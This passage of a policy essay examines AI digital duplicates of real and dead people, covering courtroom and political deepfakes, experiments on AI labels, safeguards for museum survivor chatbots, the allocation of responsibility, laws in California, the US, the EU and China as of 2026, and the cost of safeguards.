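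Mealey's reported in *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) that the state had defended the video partly by arguing that it clearly credited Wales. Horcasitas's lawyer maintained that nothing in the video disclosed who wrote the words, according to The Akron Legal News. The state also pointed out that the script was consistent with a statement Pelkey had written, which his brother read aloud in court. This seems to count against the video, because the court already had Pelkey's own words from someone who could say where they came from, and the AI likeness added words that weren't his.

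The appeal judges had no doubt that the video played a role in Lang's sentencing decision, though they conceded that the record doesn't show exactly how. Forgiveness would normally be a reason for leniency, yet Lang gave the maximum. Sympathy for Pelkey may have influenced him more than anything in the script.

Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she had meant to sway the judge. She thinks a soundbite has misrepresented Lang, who spoke for about half an hour. She also compared the video's emotional force to that of a film. The comparison is fair up to a point, because courts do let families make moving statements, but a film's audience doesn't go on to sentence someone based on what a character said.

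When the video first became public, some experts expected it to have little influence. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) quotes Maura Grossman, a University of Waterloo professor who studies AI in court cases. She saw no major legal or ethical problem, because the video was shown to a judge, not a jury, and the family had not submitted it as evidence. Lang's remarks suggest that legal training is weaker protection than she assumed. He is also due to sentence Horcasitas again, and he can't forget hearing the words in Pelkey's voice.

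### Politics: Volodymyr Zelensky and Jeanette Wolff

In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a fake video appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his people to surrender. It depended on mistaken identity, because people would obey the order only if they believed the president had given it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) calls it a near miss, because the video was too crude to fool many people. Zelensky could also reject it himself, and he called it a "childish provocation".

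The AI version of Jeanette Wolff that Germany's Social Democrats presented in June 2026 raises different problems. Wolff died in 1976, so few viewers would have thought she was really speaking, but most don't know her speeches well enough to tell her views from the party's. A party also benefits if its current positions seem to come from a Holocaust survivor, because viewers who would argue with a party spokesman may hesitate to argue with her.

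A law requiring AI labels on political videos would address the Zelensky fake if the people who made the fake obeyed the law. It would do much less about the Wolff video, whose audience already knew that it was AI.

### Experiments on labels and warnings

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who deploys a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. Clark and Lewandowsky tested the assumption behind this rule, that people who know a video is fake can disregard what it appears to show.

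In one experiment, 275 Americans watched a one-minute video of John Carter, a fictional local official. Some saw a real recording in which an actor playing Carter seemed to admit to taking a bribe. Others saw a deepfake of the same scene, in which the researchers had replaced the actor's face with another man's. A control group saw the real recording with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words.

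Before watching, some participants read a specific warning that the video was a deepfake, others read a generic warning that deepfakes exist, and the rest read no warning. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), where 0 meant "impossible to say".

| Video | Warning | Is Carter guilty? | Is it a deepfake? |
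|---|---|---|---|
| Control, with the confession inaudible | None | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake | Generic | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 1.88 |
| Real | None | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Real | Generic | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Real | Specific (and false) | 1.29 | 0.97 |

A fake confession is no evidence against Carter, so people who knew it was fake should have answered much as the control group did. Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control. With the specific warning, the increase was still 0.91 points, so the warning removed about 63% of the effect. The deepfake influenced even participants who said they believed the warning.

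The generic warning reduced belief in Carter's guilt almost as much, but it didn't help people recognise the deepfake. It also made them less willing to believe the real confession, so they seem to have become warier of both videos.

The other two experiments gave similar results. In the first, with 175 people, those who saw the deepfake with a specific warning gave Carter an average guilt rating of 0.87, against −0.40 in the control group. In the third, a deepfake showed a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. People who had been warned about the deepfake still gave an average rating of 1.04 when asked whether the influencer had eaten meat.

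Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another possible explanation. Carter was fictional, so participants may have treated even a fake confession as a clue to how the story was supposed to go. People might be more careful when judging a real man. The groups in the table were also small, with 34 to 48 people each.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran a larger test with 1,250 people in Britain. Their deepfake showed a witness in another fictional case accusing a politician of a hit-and-run, which is closer to testimony than a confession is. The warning again helped only partly. Participants who had read it thought the politician less guilty than other viewers did, but guiltier than people who had never seen the witness.

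The team gave the witness a British accent for some viewers and an Indian accent for others. The Indian accent made her more credible, though the team had expected the opposite. One possible reason is that British listeners notice flaws in synthetic speech more easily when the accent is familiar. If so, museum visitors may be slow to notice that a survivor's voice is synthetic, because many survivors speak the visitors' language with a foreign accent.

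*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-generated arguments about policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages changed views by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the labels made no significant difference.

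This result is less worrying for arguments than it sounds, because a good argument for paying student-athletes is just as good if a machine wrote it. But a claim about what happened in a camp counts as testimony only if it comes from someone who was there, so an audience that ignores the source makes a mistake.

### Why labels leave two mistakes uncorrected

An AI label shows whether a real person is speaking, so it can help keep audiences from mistaking a duplicate for the real person. The specific warning did this fairly well in the bribery experiment, raising the average deepfake rating from 0.27 to 1.88.

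A label identifying a duplicate as AI can't correct false attribution, because it applies equally to everything the duplicate says. If a duplicate of Kor quotes her in one sentence and invents the next, a visitor can't tell from the label which sentence is hers.

A duplicate can carry the authority of the person it copies even when viewers know it is AI. Lang knew he was watching an AI likeness and still responded to Pelkey's forgiveness. Psychologists have found a similar "continued influence effect", in which false information often keeps affecting people's judgement after they have read a clear correction.

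The experiments may underestimate the effect of borrowed authority, since all the people in the videos were strangers to the participants. A better test would use a person whom participants already admired. Some participants would read a statement, some would hear that person's relative read it, and some would hear it from a duplicate with an AI label. A fourth group could hear it from a duplicate that marked each invented sentence, which would show whether marking works better than a general label. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment, so the case for the safeguards below depends on how they work and on evidence from other settings.

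### Briefing people before they start

Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest telling users in advance that the duplicate may make things up. But given the results for generic warnings, a visitor who is told only that AI makes mistakes may also start to doubt real testimony, which is a bad outcome for a Holocaust museum.

A more specific briefing should work better. Staff could explain when the survivor recorded her testimony, which subjects it covers and how the duplicate signals that an answer goes beyond it. Before pupils used the Frank chatbot, a teacher could tell them that Frank's diary ends before her arrest, so nothing the chatbot says about the camps comes from it. Pupils can apply that one sentence to every answer they get.

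### Marking quotations and linking to sources

Marking directly addresses false attribution because it separates the person's own words from everything else. The Arizona court made the same distinction when it accepted the real footage of Pelkey and rejected the rest.

The mark has to accompany each sentence. Pelkey's likeness said at the start that it was AI, but that wouldn't help anyone who saw only a ten-second clip from the middle. A caption is also easy to miss or crop out. If a duplicate uses a different voice for everything the person didn't say, the distinction is part of the audio and remains when someone shares a clip. The narrator proposed earlier to protect Kor would therefore also protect her listeners.

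A link adds source grounding by letting people check the quotation. Developers must plan for this from the start, because nobody can reliably add sources to a model's sentences afterwards. The software has to answer only from passages it finds in the archive and attach a page number or recording time to each passage.

A link doesn't guarantee that the source supports the answer. The linked passage may be about something else, or the duplicate may have dropped a qualification, such as Kor's "in my own name". Someone has to check that the passage supports the duplicate's whole sentence. This check would have caught the Himmler duplicate's expression of regret, because a search of Himmler's speeches would have turned up the one at Posen.

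Few visitors will open the links, especially with a queue behind them. The links are more useful to teachers, journalists and auditors, who can find errors for everyone else. Links and marks do little to prevent borrowed authority. A political party that played a genuine recording of a survivor to support a modern policy would still be borrowing her authority, even though every word was hers.

### Auditing the answers

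In an audit, someone asks the duplicate many questions and checks the answers against the record. Kozlovski and Makhortykh propose periodic audits, followed by further training that discourages the wrong answers. The test by Zucker and colleagues is a good example because it asked about deniers' real claims in more than one language. Auditors should also ask each question several times, since a model's answers vary, and repeat the audit whenever the developer changes the model.

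An audit, like a preview by the represented person, can miss rare errors if the sample is small. Even if an auditor finds no serious errors in the answers to 300 randomly chosen questions, the true rate of serious errors could still be almost 1%. At that rate, a museum whose visitors ask its duplicate 50,000 questions a year would give them almost 500 seriously wrong answers.

Checking answers one at a time will also miss flattening, because each answer may look plausible on its own. An auditor could instead ask duplicates of ten survivors the same questions and compare the answers with the survivors' original testimonies. If the survivors disagreed about faith, revenge and forgiveness but their duplicates largely agree, the model has flattened the differences between them.

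### Using a trained guide

Kozlovski and Makhortykh also recommend that trained guides or teachers watch the conversation, step in when the duplicate misleads people, and discuss doubtful statements with them afterwards. The best evidence for this is indirect and comes from an earlier experiment, described by Spearing and colleagues, that used a misleading AI-generated article. Warning people that AI can make errors didn't reduce the article's influence by itself, but it made a later correction more effective. Together, the warning and correction eliminated the influence. This suggests that a museum should use both a briefing and a guide.

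The guide should correct an error as soon as possible and supply the right information, because people who hear only a denial may fall back on what they first heard. In a class using the Frank chatbot, the teacher could say that software wrote the reply, then explain who arrested and deported Frank. The pupils could then debate blame themselves without having to contradict Frank. The teacher could also ask whether they would have accepted the chatbot's claim from a stranger. This question addresses borrowed authority more directly than any label does.

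Guides can also introduce errors. In the museum session with Pinchas Gutter's recordings, the guide's rewording led to a slightly wrong answer. A transcript with links to the sources would help, because nobody can remember every sentence of a long conversation. Kozlovski and Makhortykh accept that interruptions make a duplicate less immersive. That may be an advantage in a classroom, because pupils who are less absorbed have more chance to question the conversation.

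A guide protects only the people in the room. A pupil who opens the same chatbot at home has nobody to correct its mistakes, so a duplicate that works well in a supervised lesson may be unsuitable for homework.

In court, the opposing lawyer has a role similar to the guide's, but needs time to prepare. Horcasitas's appeal lawyer argued that Horcasitas had no meaningful opportunity to rebut the video. Lawyers for Pelkey's family said that Arizona law doesn't require victims to disclose their statements in advance, according to The Akron Legal News. Advance notice would have let the defence object and ask who wrote the script.

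Wales told Gault that, at the new hearing, she is prepared to read aloud the script she wrote for her brother. Lang would then hear the same words from Wales herself and could ask her how she knows what Chris would have said.

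## What do developers and deployers risk, and who has the duty to mitigate?

Institutions that build duplicates or show them to people can also suffer when something goes wrong. They may have to pay damages or withdraw a product, they may lose an audience's trust, and their staff may be blamed for words none of them wrote. The Arizona courts, for example, must now sentence Horcasitas a second time because of one video.

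### What institutions have lost

In April 2023 the German magazine *Die Aktuelle* promised readers "the first interview" with Michael Schumacher, the racing driver, who has not appeared in public since a skiing accident in 2013. The answers, which included remarks about his health, came from a chatbot that imitated him, and the magazine disclosed this only at the end of the article. Within days the publisher, Funke, apologised to the family and dismissed the editor. The family later received €200,000 in compensation.

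The magazine could read the chatbot's answers before printing them, so the chatbot's unpredictability did not cause the trouble. A more accurate model would not have reduced what Funke paid, because Schumacher had given no interview and any answers attributed to him would have been false. Grammarly's owner likewise got into trouble mainly by choosing to use experts' names without permission.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh consider a harder case, in which a museum's generative duplicate says something offensive despite the museum's care. They warn that relatives might sue for defamation and that part of the audience might turn away. The risk of a lawsuit depends on the country and on whether the person duplicated is alive. Courts in the United States and England generally don't allow claims for defaming the dead, but a museum that duplicates a living survivor doesn't have that protection.

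An institution can also lose an audience without breaking any law. During the 2024 Olympics, Google showed an advertisement in which a father asks its chatbot, Gemini, to help his daughter write a fan letter to the hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. Many viewers objected that a fan should write her own letter, and Google withdrew the advertisement. It contained no duplicate, but who is speaking matters even more in testimony than in a fan letter. A museum also relies on families to entrust it with recordings, and they may stop if they dislike how it used another family's.

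Kozlovski and Makhortykh expect some of these risks to shrink as developers agree on good practice, but they think some disputes will last, such as how far a duplicate may depart from the original testimony and whether anyone should duplicate perpetrators. A museum could therefore follow the best advice available and still face public anger.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose a museum hires a company to build a generative duplicate of Eva Kor, and the company uses a language model that a large AI lab runs. The duplicate tells a school class that every survivor has a duty to forgive. A parent complains to the curator, but neither the curator nor anyone at the company or the lab wrote that sentence.

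Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. It arises when an autonomous system does something for which people would normally hold someone responsible, but the system can't bear responsibility and nobody had enough control or foresight to deserve the blame. Danaher and Nyholm note that philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist. They suggest that a duplicate's link to a particular person might make the gap easier to close, provided that person is responsible for creating and using the duplicate. That could apply to an influencer who commissions a duplicate of herself, but not to Kor, who had no part in building this one.

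The responsibility gap at the museum is smaller than it looks. Kozlovski and Makhortykh point out that a duplicate's behaviour results from many choices about its training data, goals and filters. The curator could not have predicted that particular sentence, but she could have predicted that a duplicate allowed to extrapolate would eventually overstate Kor's views on forgiveness. Similarly, a radio producer who broadcasts live phone calls doesn't know what a caller will say, but listeners can fairly blame him if he chooses to run the programme without a few seconds' delay.

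The case for a gap would be stronger if the lab changed its model overnight. The curator would have tested a different model, the company might not have noticed the change, and the lab might not know that any museum was using its model to imitate Kor. Each could truthfully say that it had not foreseen the failure. Even so, the company could have insisted on a fixed version of the model, or on advance notice of changes so that it could repeat the tests.

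Even if nobody deserves blame for the mistake, someone has to write to the school and correct the statement, and the museum is the obvious candidate. The law can also make an organisation pay damages without finding it careless, as it often does with defective products.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh worry that the curator may take the blame for behaviour she couldn't fully control. That seems more likely than a responsibility gap, in which no one takes the blame, because the parents know the museum and have probably never heard of the company that built the duplicate.

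### The credit-blame asymmetry

People may also blame the curator when the duplicate fails and overlook her when it works. Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues call this the credit-blame asymmetry. Someone who uses generative AI can deserve blame for a harmful result just by being careless. They deserve credit for a good result only if they contributed real skill or effort, and the machine may seem to have done most of the work.

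If the duplicate answers 10,000 questions well over a year, visitors will probably praise Kor's courage and the clever technology. Few will think of the curator who spent weeks deciding which questions it should refuse, but a newspaper may name her after one bad answer.

Part of this asymmetry is reasonable. People don't congratulate a pharmacist on each correct prescription, because filling prescriptions correctly is the job, and a museum has a similar duty not to misquote the dead. The idea also doesn't fit some of the curator's work well. If she designs a good lesson around the duplicate, her colleagues can see her contribution as they would in any other exhibition. She is most likely to miss out on credit for work that goes unnoticed when it succeeds, such as a filter that stops an insult.

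Kozlovski and Makhortykh fear that people who get no recognition will feel less responsible and cut corners. A curator who expects only blame may instead reject every generative duplicate, even a good one. A written record would help in both cases. If the curator notes which tests she ran, which errors she found and why she accepted the remaining risk, her director can recognise work that visitors never see. An inquiry could also use the record to tell bad luck from negligence.

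### Who should reduce the risk

Danaher and Nyholm think the duty to mitigate depends on the kind of risk. By default it falls on the party with the most control over the duplicate's impact, because that party can interrupt the events that lead to harm. This may be the user, or the company whose platform runs the duplicate. In other cases they would place the duty on whoever benefits most, such as an employer that asks its staff to use duplicates of themselves, or whoever can best pay, such as a government that can fund better cybersecurity.

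Fenwick and Jurcys read the mitigation condition more narrowly, as a duty on creators. This works when a company sells duplicates, but it is unclear who the creator is when a mourner types a description into a general chatbot. In the *Joint Letter for CA AB 1836 Oppose* (2024), CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, asked California's lawmakers to consider developers, deployers and users separately. CCIA has an obvious interest in limiting developers' liability, but the distinction is useful because each group can prevent different harms.

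The table applies the three tests to a museum, an employer and a general chatbot.

| Duplicate | Who has most control? | Who benefits most? | Who can best pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A survivor in a museum | The museum over the setting, its supplier over the software | The museum and its visitors | Often the supplier or the lab behind it |
| A worker, made by an employer | The employer | The employer | The employer |
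| A deadbot on a general chatbot | The mourner over the material, the chatbot company over the model | The mourner | The chatbot company |

The control test splits the duty between the museum and the supplier. The museum can provide a guide, brief visitors and switch the duplicate off, but only the supplier can change how the duplicate generates answers. The payment test would shift more of the burden to the supplier, especially if the museum is small. But the duty to pay for a safeguard can be separate from the duty to carry it out. The supplier could fund regular audits, and the museum could choose the historian who does them, because the supplier has a reason to approve its own product.

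Under all three tests, an employer that duplicates a worker has the duty to mitigate. It holds the worker's emails, decides what the duplicate does, gains the extra work and has more money than the worker. The company in Shandong should therefore restrict its former employee's avatar and delete it when his consent ends. The tests begin to point to different parties if a worker runs the duplicate himself, for example by sending it to a meeting in his place. He decides when it speaks for him and gains a free hour, but the employer still decides which meetings admit duplicates and can better afford to secure the duplicates.

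The disagreement is sharpest over general chatbots. Suppose a widower, Paul, pastes his late wife's messages into one and asks it to answer as her. He decides whose words it copies and who sees the replies. He also benefits most, while the company earns little beyond his usual subscription. The duty to mitigate therefore falls largely on Paul under the control test and entirely on him under the benefit test, though he is newly bereaved and may be the worst judge of the danger.

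Applying the control test to each risk separately solves this problem. Paul can leave out what his wife wrote about her sister's illness, so he should protect the sister's privacy. Only the company can make the model stop imitating his wife when he writes that he wants to die, and warn him before an update changes how the imitation talks, so it should do both.

If the company doesn't know Paul's deadbot exists, it has a fair excuse for not removing the sister's secrets before anyone complains, but not for lacking a crisis response, which it can build for every user at once. The control test should also count control that a party could reasonably have had. Otherwise a company could avoid its duties by never looking at how people use its product.

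Benefit is the weakest of the three tests, because applying it can make bereaved people pay for their own protection. It works better as a tie-breaker between organisations with similar control. Ability to pay is a good reason to make someone fund a safeguard, but a rich company with no influence over a duplicate can do little else to reduce the harm.

### An attempt at an international consensus

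Experts met in Singapore on 4 and 5 September 2025 to look for principles they could agree on. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deepfakes*, presented the result as "an International Ethical Consensus". BMJ published the paper in July 2026 under a more modest title, which added the word "towards".

Hurshman and colleagues propose a two-tier framework. It focuses on harm and proportionality, and supports that focus with four values: permission to use information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. They call the approach harm reduction, a public health term for making an activity safer instead of trying to eliminate it.

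Proportionality is the most useful of these ideas for allocating duties. A museum whose duplicate speaks to 50,000 visitors a year should have a historian check its answers, but requiring this for Paul's private conversations would be absurd. Paul's case needs more attention to who has access, because sending a link to the whole family would change who could be hurt.

The 23 authors include Nyholm, Kozlovski, Schwitzgebel, Sweeney and Jurcys, who had all written about duplicates before, so their agreement is less independent than one might expect from 23 people. The framework is also not binding, so a company that ignores it faces a penalty only if the company breaks a law.

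### The law in December 2026

Lawmakers have mostly attached duties to particular acts, such as selling a recording or offering a chatbot. They have not asked in general who controls a duplicate, who gains from it or who can pay.

| Law or proposal | Protects | Binds | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1836, in force since 2025 | Dead people whose identity had commercial value | Anyone who makes or distributes a realistic replica in a video or recording | Most ordinary dead people, and text-only deadbots |
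| California AB 2602, in force since 2025 | People hired for their services | Whoever hires them | Text-only duplicates, and many people with a lawyer or union |
| California SB 1111, signed in September 2026 | Living people | Anyone who uses a replica to sell things or to impersonate someone | Private duplicates that do neither |
| US Take It Down Act, signed in 2025 | People in sexual images published without consent | Those who publish the images, and platforms | Duplicates that involve no such images |
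| EU AI Act, Article 50, with a start date of August 2026 | Users and audiences | Providers and professional deployers | The represented person's wish not to be copied |
| China's synthetic-media rules, from 2023 and 2025 | Viewers, and people whose face or voice a service edits | Service providers, platforms and users who post | Relatives, who must rely on other laws |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI, December 2025 | Users, especially children and older people | Providers | The person imitated, in most cases |

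### California

AB 1836 extended an older law about using dead celebrities to sell things. Under the amended text, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, anyone who "produces, distributes, or makes available" a digital replica of a dead personality in a video or sound recording without consent owes the injured party $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is more. CCIA asked for separate rules for developers, deployers and users, but its request did not lead to any.

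The law covers only highly realistic copies of a voice or visual likeness, and only if the dead person's name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or because they died. It would therefore protect Robin Williams but not Bianca's grandmother Laura.

People can leave the right to someone in a will. If they don't, a surviving spouse holds half and the children share the other half, and only people who together hold more than half can give consent. Under this rule, Zhang Tianfu's son could not have authorised the tea advertisement without Zhang's widow, and she would have needed the consent of at least one of his children. Siblings don't inherit any of it automatically. Heirs can't recover damages for anything that happened before they registered their claim with the state, which disadvantages families that first learn of the right when a video appears.

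A museum would often not be liable. The law allows historical and biographical portrayals, even partly fictional ones, unless the maker intends to pass the work off as an authentic recording and succeeds. A clear AI label could therefore be enough to protect the museum from liability, even if it doesn't protect visitors from harm.

AB 2602 deals with contracts. Law professor Jennifer Rothman has written that aspiring performers routinely sign away their publicity rights, sometimes forever, to get an agent or a role. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 927*, such a clause is unenforceable if it lets a replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person, it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union agreement that covers replicas.

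The clause fails only if all these conditions hold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1111* (2026) summarises the law as if either a vague description or a lack of representation were enough, but the text requires both. A vague clause may therefore still bind a performer whose lawyer negotiated badly. The law isn't limited to actors, but an avatar that only writes messages and makes slides, like the one in Shandong, would fall outside its definition of a replica.

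SB 1111, which extends protection for living people, became law on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 1111*, 2026). Most California laws take effect the following 1 January (GovBuddy, *SB 1111*, 2026), so the new rules should apply from January 2027. They confirm that the state's right of publicity covers digital replicas and that using a replica to impersonate someone can be a crime. They also remove a presumption that helped employers who used an employee's picture incidentally in an advertisement without asking. These changes would not help Abigail against John's private chatbot.

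Another new California law makes advertisers disclose AI-generated performers, which protects audiences but not the person imitated. The industry opposed the law as a severe burden on ordinary commercial speech, according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026).

California's SB 243 comes closest to protecting Paul. Since January 2026 it has required operators of companion chatbots to maintain a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. A general chatbot counts as a companion if it can sustain a relationship with the user over many conversations. The law protects Paul as a user but gives his wife's relatives no say.

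### Federal law in the United States

Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which Kozlovski welcomed before the president signed it in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. It would probably not cover the pictures of celebrities in lingerie that Meta's bots produced, because its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct.

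The NO FAKES Act, which members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would go much further. It would give people a national right over realistic replicas of their voice and appearance, and the right could pass to their heirs. No general federal law of this kind appears to be in force, so protection still varies by state. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for instance, covers recognisable simulations of a person's voice, with exceptions for uses such as criticism.

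### The European Union

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, sound and video in a way that software can detect, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the European Commission proposed in 2025 to give existing systems more time to meet the marking duty, so some older tools may not mark their output yet.

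These duties apply to a museum and its supplier but not to Paul, because the Act does not treat someone who uses AI for purely personal reasons as a deployer. *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated* points out that transparency doesn't settle whether anyone may use an identifiable person's identity. EU data protection law comes closer to answering that question for living people. It restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes, so an employer that collected emails to run its business would need to justify using them to make a duplicate.

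A new EU directive on product liability will cover software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the producer was careless. Medically recognised psychological injury will count as harm, so the directive could help a bereaved user whose deadbot made her ill, though not relatives whose only complaint is that the deadbot exists.

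### China

China gives the families of ordinary dead people more legal protection than California does. Its Civil Code lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over misuse of the person's name, image, reputation or privacy without having to prove commercial value. Qiao Renliang's parents could have sued under this law, but they would first have had to find out who made the videos.

Rules on synthetic media have applied to service providers since January 2023. A service that edits faces or voices must prompt its customers to inform the person whose face or voice is edited and get their separate consent. This is weaker than a duty to check for consent, and a dead person can't consent. Since September 2025, further rules have required visible labels on synthetic media that could mislead the public, along with hidden marks in the files.

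In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and engage users emotionally. The draft would require providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to have a person take over if a user spoke of suicide. It would also bar services from imitating the relatives of older users, so no company could offer an automated version of the video calls that hid a son's death from his mother in Shandong. The final wording may differ, but the draft places the duty on the provider, even when the family requests and pays for the deception.

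## How do safeguards combine, conflict and raise costs?

Every duty in these laws, and every safeguard that goes beyond them, costs something to carry out. Kozlovski and Makhortykh argue that protecting several groups takes several safeguards, "thus amplifying the costs of developing and deploying digital duplicates". Their article is conceptual. They infer the higher costs from the number of groups and harms involved, and they collected no data on what any safeguard costs.

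Safeguards almost certainly make a duplicate more expensive than the same duplicate without them, but there are exceptions. A deadbot that keeps no memory between conversations needs less storage, and session limits reduce the computing bill, though they may also reduce sales. It is less certain that a well-protected duplicate costs more than a different kind of duplicate, or that it costs more once the lawsuits that safeguards can prevent are counted. For example, the €200,000 that Schumacher's family received would pay for many checks.

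### What safeguards cost

Fixed costs stay the same however many people use a duplicate. The largest published figures are for recorded testimony, where the filming is itself a safeguard because it rules out extrapolated speech. Religion News Service's *Using holograms and AI to preserve firsthand stories of the Holocaust* (2019) put the cost of recording one person for Dimensions in Testimony at $2.5 million. Max Glauben, a survivor chosen by the Dallas Holocaust museum, faced a week of filming with 18 cameras and about 1,000 questions. Lori Shepherd, who directs a Holocaust museum in Tucson, later said similar interviews in Illinois cost $1 million or more per survivor, according to Arizona Jewish Post's *Tucson's Holocaust Center Launches 3D Testimony Project*. Neither figure comes with a breakdown, so the difference doesn't show that the price has fallen. Britain's National Holocaust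 Centre had an £84,600 grant and several other funders for its own interactive testimony but still needed money to film more survivors, according to the Heritage Lottery Fund.

If 50,000 people a year talk to a recorded survivor for ten years, filming at these prices costs $2 to $5 per conversation. A prompted chatbot costs almost nothing to make, but it can make a new mistake in any conversation, so someone has to keep checking it. With a generative duplicate, much of the cost of safety therefore comes after the opening instead of before it, and the total may be higher or lower than the cost of filming.

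High fixed costs also limit who gets recorded. The foundation had completed 50 interactive interviews by December 2021, according to *Dimensions in Testimony Reaches Milestone of 50 Interactive Interviews* (2021), while its archive held nearly 55,000 ordinary testimonies. Kozlovski and Makhortykh point out that articulate survivors already get more attention than others. They hope generative AI could bring forward lesser-known voices, but expensive safeguards would make that harder.

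Costs per conversation are mainly staff time, so they depend on how long a check takes and how much the checker has to know. Nobody appears to have published figures for checking duplicates, but three studies of other material give a rough idea of the cost. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid people to judge whether short German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, had professionals check up to a minute of each of 1,500 videos for content that advertisers avoid. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) estimates the cost of having an expert review a scientific proposal.

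| Item checked | Cost with a person | Cost with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A short comment | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| Up to a minute of video | $0.65 | $0.02 to $0.04 with the most accurate models |
| A scientific proposal | $54.90 | $0.0046 for each comparison of two proposals |

A historian who checks a survivor's duplicate needs far more knowledge than someone who labels comments, so review probably costs much more than the figures in the first two rows.

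Identity checks usually cost money once per duplicate or customer, not once per conversation. Only 11 of the 93 services that Shi and DiFranzo examined described such a check, and there seems to be no published figure for how much it adds to the price. Cost can't be the only reason services leave safeguards out. Of the 63 services that used the language of comfort, healing or clinical benefit, 40 did not pair it with a crisis resource, even though adding a helpline number costs almost nothing.

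Safeguards can also cause delays. When staff at the USC Shoah Foundation find a question that led to the wrong clip, the correction takes several days or weeks, and visitors can keep getting the wrong clip in the meantime. Delay before the recording can do more damage, because survivors may die while waiting for a place or for funding. The youngest survivors are now in their 80s, and the foundation has said that it was at capacity and couldn't record more interactive interviews.

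Finally, safeguards can make a duplicate less immersive or less useful. Kozlovski and Makhortykh accept that briefings, supervision, disclaimers, session limits and the removal of memory can have this effect, but one of their main reasons for using generative AI was to make conversation more natural. If a museum adds every restriction, its duplicate will refuse many questions, pass others to a narrator and never ask one itself. Visitors will get something much like a recorded interview, but without the assurance that the survivor spoke every word. A museum that needs all those restrictions should probably use the recording instead.

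A badly designed filter can block useful answers. Hakimi and colleagues got their best results by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.2 two questions about each comment: whether it referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed them negatively. The model flagged 5,651 of 25,974 comments as hostile with this method, and 7,847 when asked one overall question. Weaker set-ups flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition. A filter with a similar fault could block Eva Kor's account of Mengele's experiments because the account describes violence against children.

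### How to calculate the risk that remains

For one group and one kind of harm, the residual risk is:

**residual risk = initial risk × (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)**

Each *e* is the effectiveness of one safeguard, the share of the harm it prevents. For example, if one safeguard prevents 80% of a harm and another prevents 50%, the residual risk is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10% of the initial risk. The formula assumes that the safeguards fail independently, so the second still prevents 50% of the harm that the first misses.

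A safeguard lowers a group's risk only if it reaches that group. For Simon, who never opened his father's deadbot, a session limit has zero effectiveness. It multiplies his risk by one, and ten such safeguards would leave it unchanged. This is the arithmetic behind Kozlovski and Makhortykh's claim. A developer can nearly eliminate one group's risk and still have to pay for a different safeguard to protect another group.

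### An invented museum

All the figures in this example are invented. A museum runs a generative duplicate of a living survivor, which has 50,000 conversations a year. Without safeguards, 1,000 of them would contain a serious error, such as a false statement about who ran a camp. The museum pays for three safeguards:

- An output filter costs $40,000 and stops 800 of the errors, at $50 each.
- Human review costs $0.50 per conversation, or $25,000, and stops half of the remaining 200 errors, at $250 each.
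- A consent process costs $30,000. It stops no errors, but it lets the survivor set terms for how the museum uses her duplicate.

The formula gives 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5, so 100 errors still reach visitors.

Review costs five times as much as the filter per error stopped because it comes second. If the museum had introduced review first, it would have stopped 500 errors at $50 each. The filter would then have stopped 400 of the other 500, at $100 each. Either way, the museum spends $65,000 and stops 900 errors. Each new layer has fewer errors left to stop, so the cost per error rises even if prices stay the same.

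If the museum counts only errors, the consent process looks like a waste of money. A manager who wants to lower the cost per error prevented would cut it first, which would make the museum's statistics look better but take away the survivor's say.

The number of visitors changes the cost per conversation a great deal:

| | 50,000 conversations | 5,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | $40,000 | $40,000 |
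| Human review | $25,000 | $2,500 |
| Consent process | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $95,000 | $72,500 |
| Total per conversation | $1.90 | $14.50 |

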